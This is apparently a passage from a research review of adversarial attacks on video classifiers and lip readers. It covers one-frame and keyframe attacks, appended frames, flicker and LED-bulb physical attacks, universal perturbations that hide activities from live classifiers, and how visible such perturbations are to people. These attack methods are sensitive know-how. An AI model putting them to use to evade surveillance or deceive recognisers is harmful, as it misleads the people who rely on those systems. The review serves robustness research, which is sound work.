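| GRU | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Pooling | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 87.3% |

They conclude that long memory makes a model easier to attack, because the LSTM and GRU had higher fooling rates than the plain recurrent network, and all three had higher rates than the pooling model. The ordering fits that explanation, but the differences are small in the white-box cases on the diagonal. Direct attacks on the pooling model succeeded 87.3% of the time, even though it passes no information between frames. Altering half the frames is often enough to outweigh the other half without propagation.

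Another difficulty is that perturbations computed on the pooling model fooled the LSTM 96.8% of the time (last column), more often than those computed on the GRU or the plain recurrent network. That attack was designed without any recurrent layer, so it can't have been optimised to exploit memory. It more likely spoiled the image features that all of these models use, and the recurrent network then carried the damage further. A one-frame attack on the pooling model would have separated the two effects much better than a 20-frame one.

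Wei and colleagues also computed a single perturbation from many training videos and added it to clips it had not been optimised for. It fooled the model on 95.2% of them.

### One-frame attacks on convolutional models

A model without a recurrent network can still be vulnerable to a one-frame attack. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) attacked three convolutional action recognisers on 4,000 clips of 32 frames each from the activity dataset Kinetics-400. They altered one frame at a time with an iterative version of FGSM and measured how often this fooled each model at each frame position. At the most effective position, changing each pixel by at most 2 grey levels fooled the three models on 83%, 73% and 60% of clips. Raising the limit to 16 grey levels increased these rates to between 97% and 100%.

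For two of the models, the best positions to attack came at every fourth frame. In I3D, the first layer's filters cover five frames and move two frames at a time, and the next layer discards every second result. The filters happen to give the most weight to the last of their five frames, with an average of 0.10 against 0.01 to 0.03 for the other four. The filter positions that remain end on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, which are the frames that were easy to attack.

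The second model, SlowFast, processes the clip along two paths, one using every frame and the other using every fourth. Altering a frame that both paths use does much more damage than altering one that only a single path uses. The third model, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames early on, and its vulnerability was fairly even across the clip, with small rises at both ends. Hwang and colleagues attribute these rises to the zeros that the network adds around the clip. Random noise in a single frame revealed the same vulnerable positions, so finding them doesn't require gradients.

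These results show that a model can rely on a few frames much more heavily than its input length suggests, but they don't show how far a change spreads inside the network.

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) got a very different result for I3D in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*. In their tests, the one-frame version of Wei and colleagues' attack fooled an LSTM model on 52.8% of UCF101 clips but I3D on only 10.1%. On HMDB51, another set of action clips, the rates were 95.2% and 5.7%. The difference from Hwang and colleagues' result could come from the position of the altered frame, since most positions have little effect on I3D's output, but the datasets and perturbation limits also differed.

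Mu and colleagues' own attack slightly shifts pixels and changes their brightness. It chooses which frame to alter by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next one. The attack fooled the LSTM model on 57.2% of UCF101 clips, compared with 56.2% without the search, so the choice of frame hardly mattered for that model. This would be expected if the recurrent network spreads the effect widely.

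### Choosing the frames to alter

Later attacks choose frames according to how the model responds to them. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhipeng Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this without gradients, using only the model's top label and its probability. The attack starts from the difference between the clip and a video of another activity, which is large enough to change the label when added in full. It then leaves out the change to one frame at a time. If the model still gives the wrong label a high probability when frame 7 is left unchanged, the change to frame 7 isn't needed. The attack drops the changes to the least important frames in order, as long as the average change stays within a bound.

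The method fooled both target models on every test clip, but at the chosen settings it altered most frames, about 13 out of 16 on UCF101 when it selected only frames. Choosing the frames also requires queries to the model. Compared with altering everything, frame selection cut the median number of queries by 9% for a convolutional model and raised it by 19% for an LSTM model. In a trial on 30 videos with no bound on the average change, the attack altered only 2.6 frames per clip and still succeeded every time, but the average change in the altered frames was about twice as large as at the tightest bound.

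*TenAd* points out a weakness in this ranking: it (*TenAd*, 2025) judges frames one at a time.

If two frames carry the same evidence for the wrong label, leaving out only one of them does not weaken the attack. The method therefore ranks both as unimportant, even though leaving out both would make the attack fail.

In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*, used gradients instead. Their method runs the model once, gives each of 16 frames a weight based on its gradient, and selects frames in descending order until they hold 30% of the total weight. It then applies an L2,1 attack to those frames. They compared this with altering the first few frames, as Wei and colleagues had done, and with altering the frames that differ most from the one before. All three choices fooled the models every time on UCF101, but they needed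 different numbers of steps:

| Frames chosen by | Convolutional model | LSTM model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 114 | 35 |
| Position (first frames) | 144 | 51 |
| Difference from the previous frame | 163 | 57 |

The paper gives a "sparse rate" of 80% to 82% for the gradient method on UCF101. It defines this rate as the share of frames altered, but the figures must be the share left clean, which means the attack altered about three of the 16 frames in each clip. The method never needs to alter more than five, because the five highest-weighted frames always hold at least 5/16, or 31%, of the total weight.

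Movement was the worst guide of the three in this comparison. However, *FeatureFool* (2025) builds its perturbation from a feature map of the frame with the most movement, as measured by optical flow, and does better with that frame than with a random one. The two findings don't conflict directly, because the methods use the chosen frame for different purposes.

Other recent work trains a program by trial and error to choose which frames and regions to change. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes several such attacks, including AstFocus, which selects frames and regions within them together. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two agents, one to choose frames and one to choose regions. A white-box attacker can get much of the information needed for these choices from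 a gradient in a single pass.

### Adding frames to the end

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added a black closing card with the words "thanks for watching" to a 24-frame clip and perturbed only the added frames. Two adversarial frames fooled six action recognisers on 95.1% to 100% of the UCF101 clips that the models had classified correctly. In the paper's main example, the card alone did not change the label from bench press, but the perturbed card changed it to surfing.

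The attack on the LSTM model succeeded every time, with an average change of 0.02 in the added frames, compared with 0.20 for an attack on the original frames. This result may not show that changes propagate far between frames. In a forward recurrent network, frames at the end can't affect the outputs at earlier frames. If the model takes its label from the last output, the attacker controls the frames closest to that output, and the effect only has to pass through a few time steps.

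Making the model output a wrong label chosen in advance was harder. The added frames produced the chosen label on 53.2% of UCF101 clips for the LSTM model and 27.4% for one version of I3D, while changing the original frames did so on 61.6% and 84.6%, respectively.

A closing card would work poorly against a lip reader because it has no mouth for the software to crop. The attacker could instead add frames of the speaker with closed lips. Against a CTC model such as LipNet, these frames would provide extra time steps in which to insert words at the end of the sentence. Removing words the speaker said would still require the added frames to affect the earlier time steps that support those words.

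### Video language models

Models that answer questions about video often process only a sample of the frames, so a sparse attack, which alters only a few frames, can miss the ones the model uses. If a model takes 8 frames out of 300, a single altered frame chosen at random has a 2.7% chance of being among them. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) warns that altering specific frames may fail against models that sample differently, and its attack perturbs every frame.

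*VidDoS* (2026), an attack designed to make such models produce needlessly long answers, faces a related problem. Sampling and combining frames dilutes faint noise spread over the whole picture, so the attack mainly uses a concentrated patch that replaces part of the image. Lip readers such as LipNet process every frame, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which ones the model will use. Dilution may still weaken an attack when a model combines many time steps into one answer.

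### What carries over to lip readers

The weakness at every fourth frame probably doesn't carry over to the lip readers described earlier. The LRW word classifier and the later version of LipNet produce one output per frame, so they don't discard time steps as I3D does. The effect of padding at the ends of a clip could carry over, but in LRW the target word is in the middle of the clip.

Bidirectional networks should also change which frames are most useful to an attacker. If 90% of a change's effect carries over from each frame to the next in both directions, changing the middle frame of a 29-frame clip has about 1.6 times the total effect of changing the first or last frame. In a forward network, the early frames are the most useful, and Wei and colleagues put their altered frames there. An attacker who did the same on LRW against a bidirectional network would be using some of the least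 useful frames, most of which belong to other words.

The biggest difference is how the evidence is spread across frames. A swimming pool is visible in nearly every frame of a swimming clip, so an attacker who alters one frame has to overcome 39 others that support the right answer. The evidence for a spoken consonant may last only two or three frames. To turn "pie" into "tie", the attacker mainly has to hide the moment when the lips close, and altering those few frames could work without any propagation. If the attacker alters frames elsewhere in the clip, the attack depends entirely on propagation, which has to outweigh clear evidence from the mouth itself.

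It's hard to predict how well that would work. Assael and colleagues built LipNet to use context over time, partly because people lip-read longer words more accurately, and adding a bidirectional LSTM raised the LRW classifier's accuracy by five percentage points. Both facts suggest that distant frames matter. But the LRW classifier also learned to ignore neighbouring words, so it may be less affected by changes outside the target word.

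When a decoder relies on its own earlier output, an altered frame that changes one word can also change later words through the text alone. A researcher who counted only wrong words would mistake this for an effect spreading between video frames.

### A direct test on a lip reader

Ma and colleagues set limits on how much each pixel could change, but did not restrict their attacks to particular frames, so their results can't show how far a change travels. The missing experiment is simple to run on the LRW classifier. For each of the 29 frames, the researcher would compute a perturbation δ⁽ᵗ⁾ that alters only frame t, using BIM with the same limit every time. Besides recording whether the word changes, they would measure how much the sequence model's internal state h changes at every time step s:

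$$D_{t,s}=\big\|h_s(x+\delta^{(t)})-h_s(x)\big\|_2$$

This gives 841 values per clip. The classifier's first layer covers five frames, so it can directly cause changes up to two steps from the altered frame. Changes further away must have passed through the sequence model. Averaging the values at each distance over many clips would give a measured decay rate to replace the one assumed in the examples above.

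A large change in the internal state doesn't prove that propagation caused the wrong word. To test this, the researcher could take the word scores from the altered run at the five steps nearest the changed frame and from the clean run at all the others, then combine them as usual. If the result is still the wrong word, the changes at the nearest steps were enough to cause the error, but if the right word comes back, the error also depended on changes at more distant steps.

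The experiment needs two comparisons. Adding random noise of the same size would show whether the attack does more than disturb the picture. Removing each frame in turn would show how much the model depends on it, and *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2023) offers a framework for testing recognisers on incomplete video. Using LRW's word boundaries, the researcher could also sort the fooling rates by whether the altered frame falls inside the target word. A high rate for frames well outside the word would be the clearest sign that a perturbation in one part of a clip affects how the model reads another.

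## Measuring whether the altered video looks unaltered

No study of attacks on lip readers appears to have asked viewers whether the altered clips look altered. Researchers still often call their perturbations imperceptible, usually because the perturbation has a small norm or because they judged the frames by eye themselves. Most of the usual measures also treat a video as a set of separate images, so they miss flicker, which people see very well at ordinary frame rates.

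### Six kinds of evidence

A claim that a perturbation is imperceptible can rest on any of the following:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | The largest perturbation the attack allows | Where and when the change falls, and how well the picture hides it |
| Mean absolute perturbation | The average size of the change per pixel | The same, and a whole-clip average also dilutes a large change in one frame |
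| Image-similarity score, averaged over frames | How closely each altered frame resembles the original | The order of the frames |
| Change between frames | How far the perturbation jumps from one frame to the next | Noise that stays still |
| Researchers' own inspection | Whether the people who made the attack notice it | What someone with no stake in the answer would notice |
| Trial with viewers | How often other people notice it | Other screens, other viewers and other questions |

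Wei and colleagues called mean absolute perturbation "perceptibility", although its formula doesn't account for human perception. They said the human eye can't see the changes, but they based this on still frames, which can't show flicker.

The two most common similarity scores are SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in two images, and identical images score 1. LPIPS feeds both images to a neural network and measures how much the network's internal values differ between them. *ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) lists LPIPS and a multi-scale version of SSIM among the measures that don't model vision over time. It also reports that averaging image scores over frames predicts video quality surprisingly well. This supports using such averages for compressed or blurred video, but an attacker can choose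 patterns that compression and blur rarely produce.

### A steady change and a flickering one

Take again the two changes to the illustrative 29-frame clip, a steady one that brightens every frame by 4 levels and a reversing one that alternates between 4 levels brighter and 4 darker. Suppose every pixel starts at a brightness of 128. A simple measure of change between frames averages the jump in the perturbation over all n pixels and all T − 1 pairs of neighbouring frames:

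$$R(\delta)=\frac{1}{(T-1)\,n}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\delta_{t,i}-\delta_{t-1,i}\big|$$

| Measure | Steady change | Reversing change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel | 4 | 4 |
| L2 norm of each frame | 352 | 352 |
| Mean absolute perturbation | 4 | 4 |
| SSIM, averaged over frames | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Change between frames, R | 0 | 8 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two. SSIM is nearly perfect for both because a uniform offset doesn't change contrast or structure and barely affects the brightness term.

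Computing R requires the original clip. *FeatureFool* uses an index of temporal inconsistency that needs only the altered one. It takes the previous frame, moves its pixels along the estimated motion, and compares the result ω with the current frame x:

$$\sum_k c_k\,(x_k-\omega_k)^2$$

The weight c_k can exclude pixels with no reliable match. In the reversing clip, the attack adds 8², or 64, to the squared mismatch of each matched pixel. Errors in the motion estimate also raise the index, even in an unaltered clip. The attacked video's index is therefore hard to interpret without the original's.

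The *FeatureFool* results show how these scores change as an attack gets stronger. Against C3D, a convolutional action recogniser, raising the strength setting from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the success rate from 29% to 95%. SSIM fell from 0.92 to 0.39 and the inconsistency index rose from 2.0 to 10.6, so the strongest version must be obvious. Against I3D, raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the success rate from 26% to 72%, while SSIM fell only from 0.91 to 0.87 and the index rose only from 3.2 to 3.7. Neither score has a known value at which viewers start to notice changes, so it is hard to tell whether the stronger attack on I3D is also more visible.

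### What people can see at 25 frames per second

Vision researchers describe faint flicker by its contrast, the size of the swing in brightness divided by the average brightness. Sensitivity is one divided by the smallest contrast a person can detect. *elaTCSF* (Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues, 2025) measured sensitivity in 16 people who watched flickering discs and full screens on a television. Sensitivity peaked at about 8 Hz (cycles per second) and was higher for larger flickering areas.

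Their model extends a formula from an industry display standard, in which ω is the flicker frequency in hertz:

$$S(\omega)=\Big|\,\xi\big[(1+2\pi i\omega\tau)^{-n_1}-\zeta\,(1+2\pi i\omega\kappa\tau)^{-n_2}\big]\Big|$$

The constants, fitted to measurements from 1958, are ξ = 148.7, τ = 0.00267, κ = 1.834, ζ = 0.882, n₁ = 15 and n₂ = 16. They give:

| Flicker frequency | Sensitivity | Smallest visible contrast |
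|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 38 | 2.6% |
| 8 Hz | 172 | 0.58% |
| 12.5 Hz | 149 | 0.67% |
| 30 Hz | 27 | 3.7% |

A perturbation that reverses every frame flickers at 12.5 Hz in video at 25 frames per second, close to the frequency where people are most sensitive to flicker. At 60 frames per second it would flicker at 30 Hz, where people are less than a fifth as sensitive.

On a typical screen, light output rises with roughly the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so a swing of 4 levels around 128 changes the light by about 2.2 × 4/128, or 6.9%. Because the alternation is abrupt, its 12.5 Hz component is larger by a factor of 4/π, which gives a contrast of 8.8%, or 13 times the threshold. Even a swing of one level gives 3.3 times the threshold.

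These estimates are for a plain field, and a moving, textured face hides some flicker. The one-level version might well go unnoticed in real footage, but a factor of 13 is a lot to hide. The steady version doesn't flicker, and a viewer without the original would have no reason to suspect that a picture 4 levels brighter had been altered.

Most attacks on lip readers produce fine-grained noise instead of a uniform offset. If the signs of a 4-level FGSM perturbation were random, they would nearly cancel over a frame of 7,744 pixels, leaving an average offset of about 4/√7,744, or 0.05 levels. The formula doesn't cover the pixel-scale shimmer that remains. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined 18 sets of measurements and stress that the effects of fineness and flicker rate can't be modelled separately. *The temporal frequency tuning of continuous flash suppression reveals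 peak suppression* reports that, for striped patterns, people are generally more sensitive to slow changes than to fast ones, with sensitivity starting to decline at 8 to 10 Hz. So fine noise that stays still could be easier to see than noise that changes every frame, the reverse of the whole-frame case. A low R therefore suggests that a uniform offset will be hard to see, but it may not mean the same for pixel noise.

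If the attacker alters only the mouth crop and pastes it back, the perturbation stops abruptly at the border. A steady 4-level brightening that nobody would notice over the whole picture could appear as a faint box around the mouth. Sharp edges also make flicker easier to see. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* found that ten people stopped seeing flicker in uniform light near 65 Hz but detected it above 500 Hz when the light contained an edge. An attacker could fade the perturbation out towards the border, though this would probably make the attack less effective.

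An attack that puts 21.5 levels of noise into a single frame shows it for only 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second, but a viewer who pauses on that frame can study the noise for as long as they like. With the reversing offset, a paused frame looks normal, and the viewer has to step through the frames to see the brightness jump. A person reading captions is unlikely to pause or step through the video, but an investigator checking a disputed recording probably would.

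### An attack made only of flicker

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) presents an attack on action recognition that uses only flicker. In each frame, the attack adds one number to every red value, another to every green value and a third to every blue value. The main target, I3D, takes 90-frame clips, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers, whereas an ordinary attack on the same clip could change 13.5 million pixel values.

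They describe a pattern by its thickness, which is its mean absolute perturbation, and its roughness, the average jump from one frame to the next:

$$\text{thickness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t,c}|\qquad\qquad\text{roughness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c}|$$

Here c runs over the three colours, and the first frame follows the last. Both figures are percentages of the brightness range. The optimiser penalises squared versions of both, along with sudden changes of direction, which look like sparkle. Once the wrong label leads by a set margin, increasing its lead no longer lowers the loss, so the remaining steps make the pattern smaller and smoother.

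These are the results for I3D on the activity dataset Kinetics-400:

| Pattern computed for | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One activity | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video, with any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

A thickness of 1% is 2.6 grey levels, and 15.5% is about 40. The general patterns are therefore strong flashes of colour. Some of their effect comes from the flashing itself: with offsets limited to 20% of the range, random flicker fooled I3D on 32% to 48% of videos, compared with 93% for the computed pattern.

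Pony and colleagues also attacked one clip of a juggler twice. Penalising only thickness gave a pattern with a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. Penalising only roughness raised the thickness to 7.45% and lowered the roughness to 2.20%. They found the second pattern less noticeable, even though its average change was two and a half times as large. A pattern that fully reverses at every frame has a roughness of exactly twice its thickness, and the first pattern comes close to this, with a ratio of about 1.6. The comparison fits the vision research well, but it covers only one clip, and Pony and colleagues judged the results themselves.

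They describe the flicker as unnoticeable "in some cases", which is fair. The average roughness of the single-video patterns is 2.1 grey levels, about the same as an offset alternating between plus and minus one. By the estimate above, such an offset is visible on a plain field but may be invisible in a busy scene. Visibility also depends on colour, but the roughness formula gives the three channels equal weight. *Temporal sensitivity for achromatic and chromatic flicker across the visual cortex* confirms that the flicker rate people are most sensitive to differs between colour and brightness.

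Wei and colleagues expected that altering fewer frames would make an attack harder to see, whereas Pony and colleagues avoid sparse patterns because they think an isolated change looks unnatural. Each group may be right about its own kind of perturbation, though neither ran a trial to check. Viewers would notice a single frame that suddenly turns pink, but faint pixel noise in one frame is gone before most people could register it.

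### The attack with a light bulb

A uniform offset resembles a change in lighting, so Pony and colleagues also produced it with a colour LED bulb, which a computer controlled over Wi-Fi while a person performed an activity in front of a camera. They set the bulb to about half its maximum brightness so that the pattern could darken or brighten the scene, and calibrated its colours to the camera. They couldn't synchronise the bulb with the start of a clip, so they used patterns that work from any starting frame.

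According to the longer 2020 version of the paper, the camera recorded 25 frames per second, and the computer classified the latest 90 frames twice a second. The attack therefore took up to 3.6 seconds to reach full effect, and the wrong label remained for a similar time after the flicker stopped.

In one version, the attackers filmed the scene beforehand and computed a pattern for it. When they replayed the pattern in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes, I3D labelled ironing as drawing. In the other version, they knew nothing about the scene in advance and used a general pattern, which they state is "visible to the human observer". They suggest it for systems that no person watches, or for viewers who would not find a flickering light suspicious. The evidence for both versions is example videos without a fooling rate, so it shows that the physical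 attack can work but not how often.

None of the lip-reading attacks described earlier uses flicker. Flicker would have one advantage against lip readers, because light on the speaker's face reaches the mouth crop however the software aligns and resizes it. But if the lip reader converts video to grey, the attacker controls only one number per frame instead of three, or 29 in total for an LRW clip. If it also subtracted each frame's average brightness, it would cancel a uniform digital offset entirely. A flickering lamp would still have some effect, since it brightens skin more than the dark inside of the mouth.

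### What the lip-reading studies report

Ma and colleagues judged by eye whether the video noise was visible. They call it imperceptible at every budget for words, but very perceptible at the largest budget for sentences. Their demonstration page, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, lists video budgets of up to 16 for the word clips and only up to 8 for the sentence clips, so the noise they call very perceptible has a lower listed budget than some of the noise they call imperceptible.

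The inconsistent units may explain this. Under one interpretation, the largest perturbation is 4 grey levels for words and about 6.6 for sentences. The limit for sentences also covers changes to the sound, so the researchers may have heard some of what they found so perceptible. Either way, they used "imperceptible" based on their own impression, knowing which clips they had altered.

The demonstration page lets readers judge the clips for themselves, an option most papers don't offer. The test isn't blind, though, because the unaltered clip comes first in each row and every other clip is labeled with its perturbation budget.

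None of this research includes deaf lip readers. They would be the most demanding viewers, since they watch mouths closely for information that others get from sound. They could also judge whether the altered clip still shows the same word, which no similarity score measures.

### Recent trials with viewers

Researchers have run such trials for other kinds of attack, and the one closest to lip video used videos of faces. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) adds perturbations to face videos so that any later forgery shows purple blotches. Forty people recruited online watched a shuffled mix of clips and marked any that seemed suspicious or fake. They marked 0.8% of the unaltered videos and 3.26% of the perturbed ones.

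Both numbers are tiny, but one is four times the other. The mixture included forgeries with the purple blotches, and faint noise would hardly seem suspicious beside them. Viewers can also notice grain in a video without thinking the video is fake.

For still images, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) provides good evidence against relying on a norm to measure how visible a perturbation is. The researchers showed ten people 40 images from four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

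In a second test, people labelled single images as clean or perturbed. They caught 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Those rates don't show how well people can tell the images apart, because that also depends on how often they flag clean ones. The usual model of such decisions assumes that clean and altered items both vary in how odd they look, with the same spread, and that each viewer has a cutoff. If H is the share of altered items a viewer flags and F the share of clean ones, the chance of picking the altered item from a pair is

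$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With H at 42% and F also at 42%, P is 50% and the viewer is guessing. With F at 5%, P is 85%. For the face videos, 3.26% and 0.8% give about 66%, so cautious viewers who flag almost nothing may still be able to tell the difference fairly often.

*Bones of Contention* (2025) tested moving stimuli without faces, attacking systems that recognise actions from the motion of a skeleton figure. Among 80 participants, 92.5% chose the original label for the altered motions. This shows that the meaning survived, but not whether people could see the change. The researchers discarded answers given in under eight seconds, because every motion lasted at least that long.

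### What a sound trial would need

A trial of lip-reading attacks could show each viewer the same clip twice, once clean and once altered, in random order and at normal speed, and ask which was altered. Cai and colleagues used this two-interval method for flicker, with 75% correct as the threshold. Viewers must always choose, so even those reluctant to call a clip fake show whether they can see the difference. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, recommends a five-point scale over a forced label of "modified" or "unmodified". Its objection to forced labels applies to judging one image alone, so the trial could use the scale in a second task where viewers see each clip on its own, as an ordinary audience would.

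Testing lip video at several budgets is better than testing at one, because it would show the budget at which people begin to notice the changes, which could then be compared with the budget at which the model begins to fail. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that included each image unaltered and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. The same plan for lip video would need about 400 independent judgements at each budget to estimate the percentage correct to within 5 points. Including some obviously altered clips would identify viewers who aren't watching.

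Viewing conditions should be controlled as carefully as the questions. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tested everyone in one room on one 27-inch monitor and showed each image for two seconds, conditions that online studies can't guarantee. Viewers should see the mouth at its original size within the whole frame. On a 27-inch screen 1,920 pixels wide, seen from 60 centimetres, a mouth region 112 pixels wide spans about 3.3 degrees of the visual field. Enlarging it four times in width and height multiplies the area by 16 and, in Cai and colleagues' model, roughly doubles the sensitivity to flicker, leaving aside differences between central and peripheral vision. Enlargement also makes pixel noise coarser and easier to see. A trial that showed only enlarged crops would exaggerate how visible the attack is, but it would also leave out the border between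 the crop and the rest of the face.

Viewers should see the clips both with and without sound. Silent viewing matches the situations in which people rely on a lip reader, and it makes viewers attend only to the picture. When there is sound, the altered and unaltered clips need the same clean soundtrack, or viewers could hear changes that an audio-visual attack made to the audio. Viewers who are allowed to pause the clips should be tested in a separate condition.

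Deaf and hearing lip readers would also write down the word they see before answering questions about picture quality. The test needs words they can usually read in the clean clip, because otherwise a failure on the altered clip can't be attributed to the perturbation. Words that models recognize won't necessarily qualify, since people and models succeeded on different words in Jain and Harte's comparison. With suitable words, a drop in the lip readers' accuracy would mean that the perturbation had changed the visible speech, while unchanged accuracy would place the error in the model.

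Mantiuk and colleagues developed ColorVideoVDP, a measure that could help choose clips before the trial. It models sensitivity to flicker, colour and fine detail together, and accounts for the screen's size, brightness and distance. They trained it on streaming and display faults, so its scores for adversarial noise would need checking against viewers' answers. It doesn't model where people look, which on a talking face is often the mouth. Because the measure is differentiable, an attacker could also use it in place of the norm in the attack's objective. The optimiser would then put the perturbation where the measure predicts that people won't see it.

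## Tests with unknown models, shifted clips and compressed video

White-box attacks on lip readers rely on knowing the model's parameters, the frame at which the clip starts and the exact pixels the model receives. Researchers have withheld each of these from the attacker in tests on action recognition and related tasks, but apparently not in tests on lip readers. Attacks designed to work without the missing knowledge usually still succeeded on most clips, while other attacks often failed.

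### When the clip starts a few frames later

A classifier that monitors a live stream processes it in windows, for example 16 frames at a time. An attacker who perturbs the stream can't tell where each window will begin. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, studied how much this affects attacks on the action recogniser C3D.

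Suppose the attacker has computed 16 perturbation frames, p₁ to p₁₆, and repeats them along the stream. If the window starts three frames late, the classifier receives p₄ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₃. The network's response to a frame depends on its place in the window, partly because C3D repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs of time steps, and a shift of one frame changes the pairs. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues computed BIM perturbations for the same footage with every possible starting point. When a frame was fifth in one window and ninth in another, its two perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.39.

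A live attacker also has no time to compute a new perturbation for each clip. Li and colleagues therefore trained a generator network to produce one "universal" perturbation that works on footage it has never seen, with no pixel changing by more than 10 grey levels. During training, the software rotates the perturbation p by every offset o from 0 to 15, so that frames pushed off one end return at the other:

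$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big[\lambda\sum_{x\in A}-\log\big(1-Q(x+\mathrm{roll}(p,o))\big)+\sum_{x\in B}-\log Q(x+\mathrm{roll}(p,o))\Big]$$

Here Q is the probability of the correct label. The set A contains clips of the activity the attacker wants to hide, and B contains all other clips. The second term keeps the labels in B correct, so that the system seems to work normally.

The table shows how often C3D mislabelled the activity in A, averaged over all offsets for the first two perturbations. The last column is for a perturbation that repeats a single frame, so the offset makes no difference.

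| Hidden activity | No attack | Trained for one starting point | Trained over all offsets | One frame repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 4.5% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Sliding hand right | 12.9% | 52.4% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Shaking hand | 6.3% | 57.8% | 79.0% | 70.9% |

With the window perfectly aligned, the fixed perturbation hid lipstick clips 84.5% of the time, so training over offsets costs almost nothing. On one lipstick clip, the fixed perturbation worked only at offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 15. (An offset of 15 is one frame off in the other direction, because the pattern repeats.)

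The repeated frame did as well as the moving pattern on lipstick and less well on hand shaking. It also lowered C3D's accuracy on the other gestures from 89.9% to 54.8%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the gestures depend on movement, whereas C3D can recognise the activities in the lipstick dataset mostly from appearance. Spoken words are more like the gestures, so a pattern that never changes would probably be a weak attack on a lip reader, and the attacker would have to deal with timing.

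The severity of that problem depends on the task. Someone who alters a stored video knows where it starts, and a sentence model such as LipNet reads the whole file. Live captioning is harder to attack. The LRW word classifier keeps every time step, so shifting its window should disrupt the attack less than it does with C3D. But a perturbation frame computed for closed lips would still have little effect on an open mouth.

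### Universal noise with five settings

Li and colleagues still needed the model's parameters. *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack, U3D, that doesn't. U3D uses noise functions from computer graphics, which artists use to draw natural-looking textures, rather than choosing pixel values one by one. It extends these functions over time so that the texture changes smoothly from frame to frame. One version has five settings, including the texture's horizontal and vertical wavelengths and its wavelength over time.

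The attacker chooses the settings s on a substitute model that is publicly available. Let h_d(v) be the values that the substitute computes at layer d for a video v, after a rescaling step. The search looks for

$$\max_{s}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{v,\tau}\sum_d\big\|h_d(v)-h_d\big(v+\mathrm{roll}(\xi_s,\tau)\big)\big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\xi_s\|_\infty\le 8$$

where ξ_s is the noise and τ is a random shift in time. The aim is to disturb the internal values as much as possible, because different networks tend to compute similar ones.

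Xie and colleagues tuned the noise on C3D with one set of videos and tested it on UCF101. It fooled C3D on 83% to 85% of clips and I3D, which they had not used for tuning, on 80% to 83%. Li and colleagues' perturbation, also made for C3D, fooled C3D on 80.2% of clips and I3D on only 54.4%. When Xie and colleagues tried ten different starting points for the noise in each video, the rates on UCF101 stayed between 80% and 85%.

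U3D's type of noise with random settings fooled the two models on 40% to 43% of clips, compared with 2% to 5% for independent random pixel values. About half of U3D's success therefore comes from the type of texture, without tuning. Smooth moving texture seems to confuse these models generally, which makes it less surprising that the attack transfers so well.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether clips that fool one of five model designs fool the others, and report transfer rates of 81% to 97%. These rates cover only the clips that fooled the first model, so the share of all clips that fool both models is lower.

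They also showed pairs of videos to 74 students. The students saw a difference in 3.6% of the pairs with U3D noise, 85.4% of the pairs with Li and colleagues' perturbation, and 2% of the identical pairs.

### Attacks computed on still images

Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, went further and used no video model at all. They computed a 32-frame perturbation with an ordinary image classifier and 10,000 still photographs. Each step adds perturbation frame δ_n to a photograph x and lowers

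$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathrm{sim}\big(F(x+\eta_k),F(x+\delta_n)\big)+\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\mathrm{sim}\big(F(x+\delta_n),F(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

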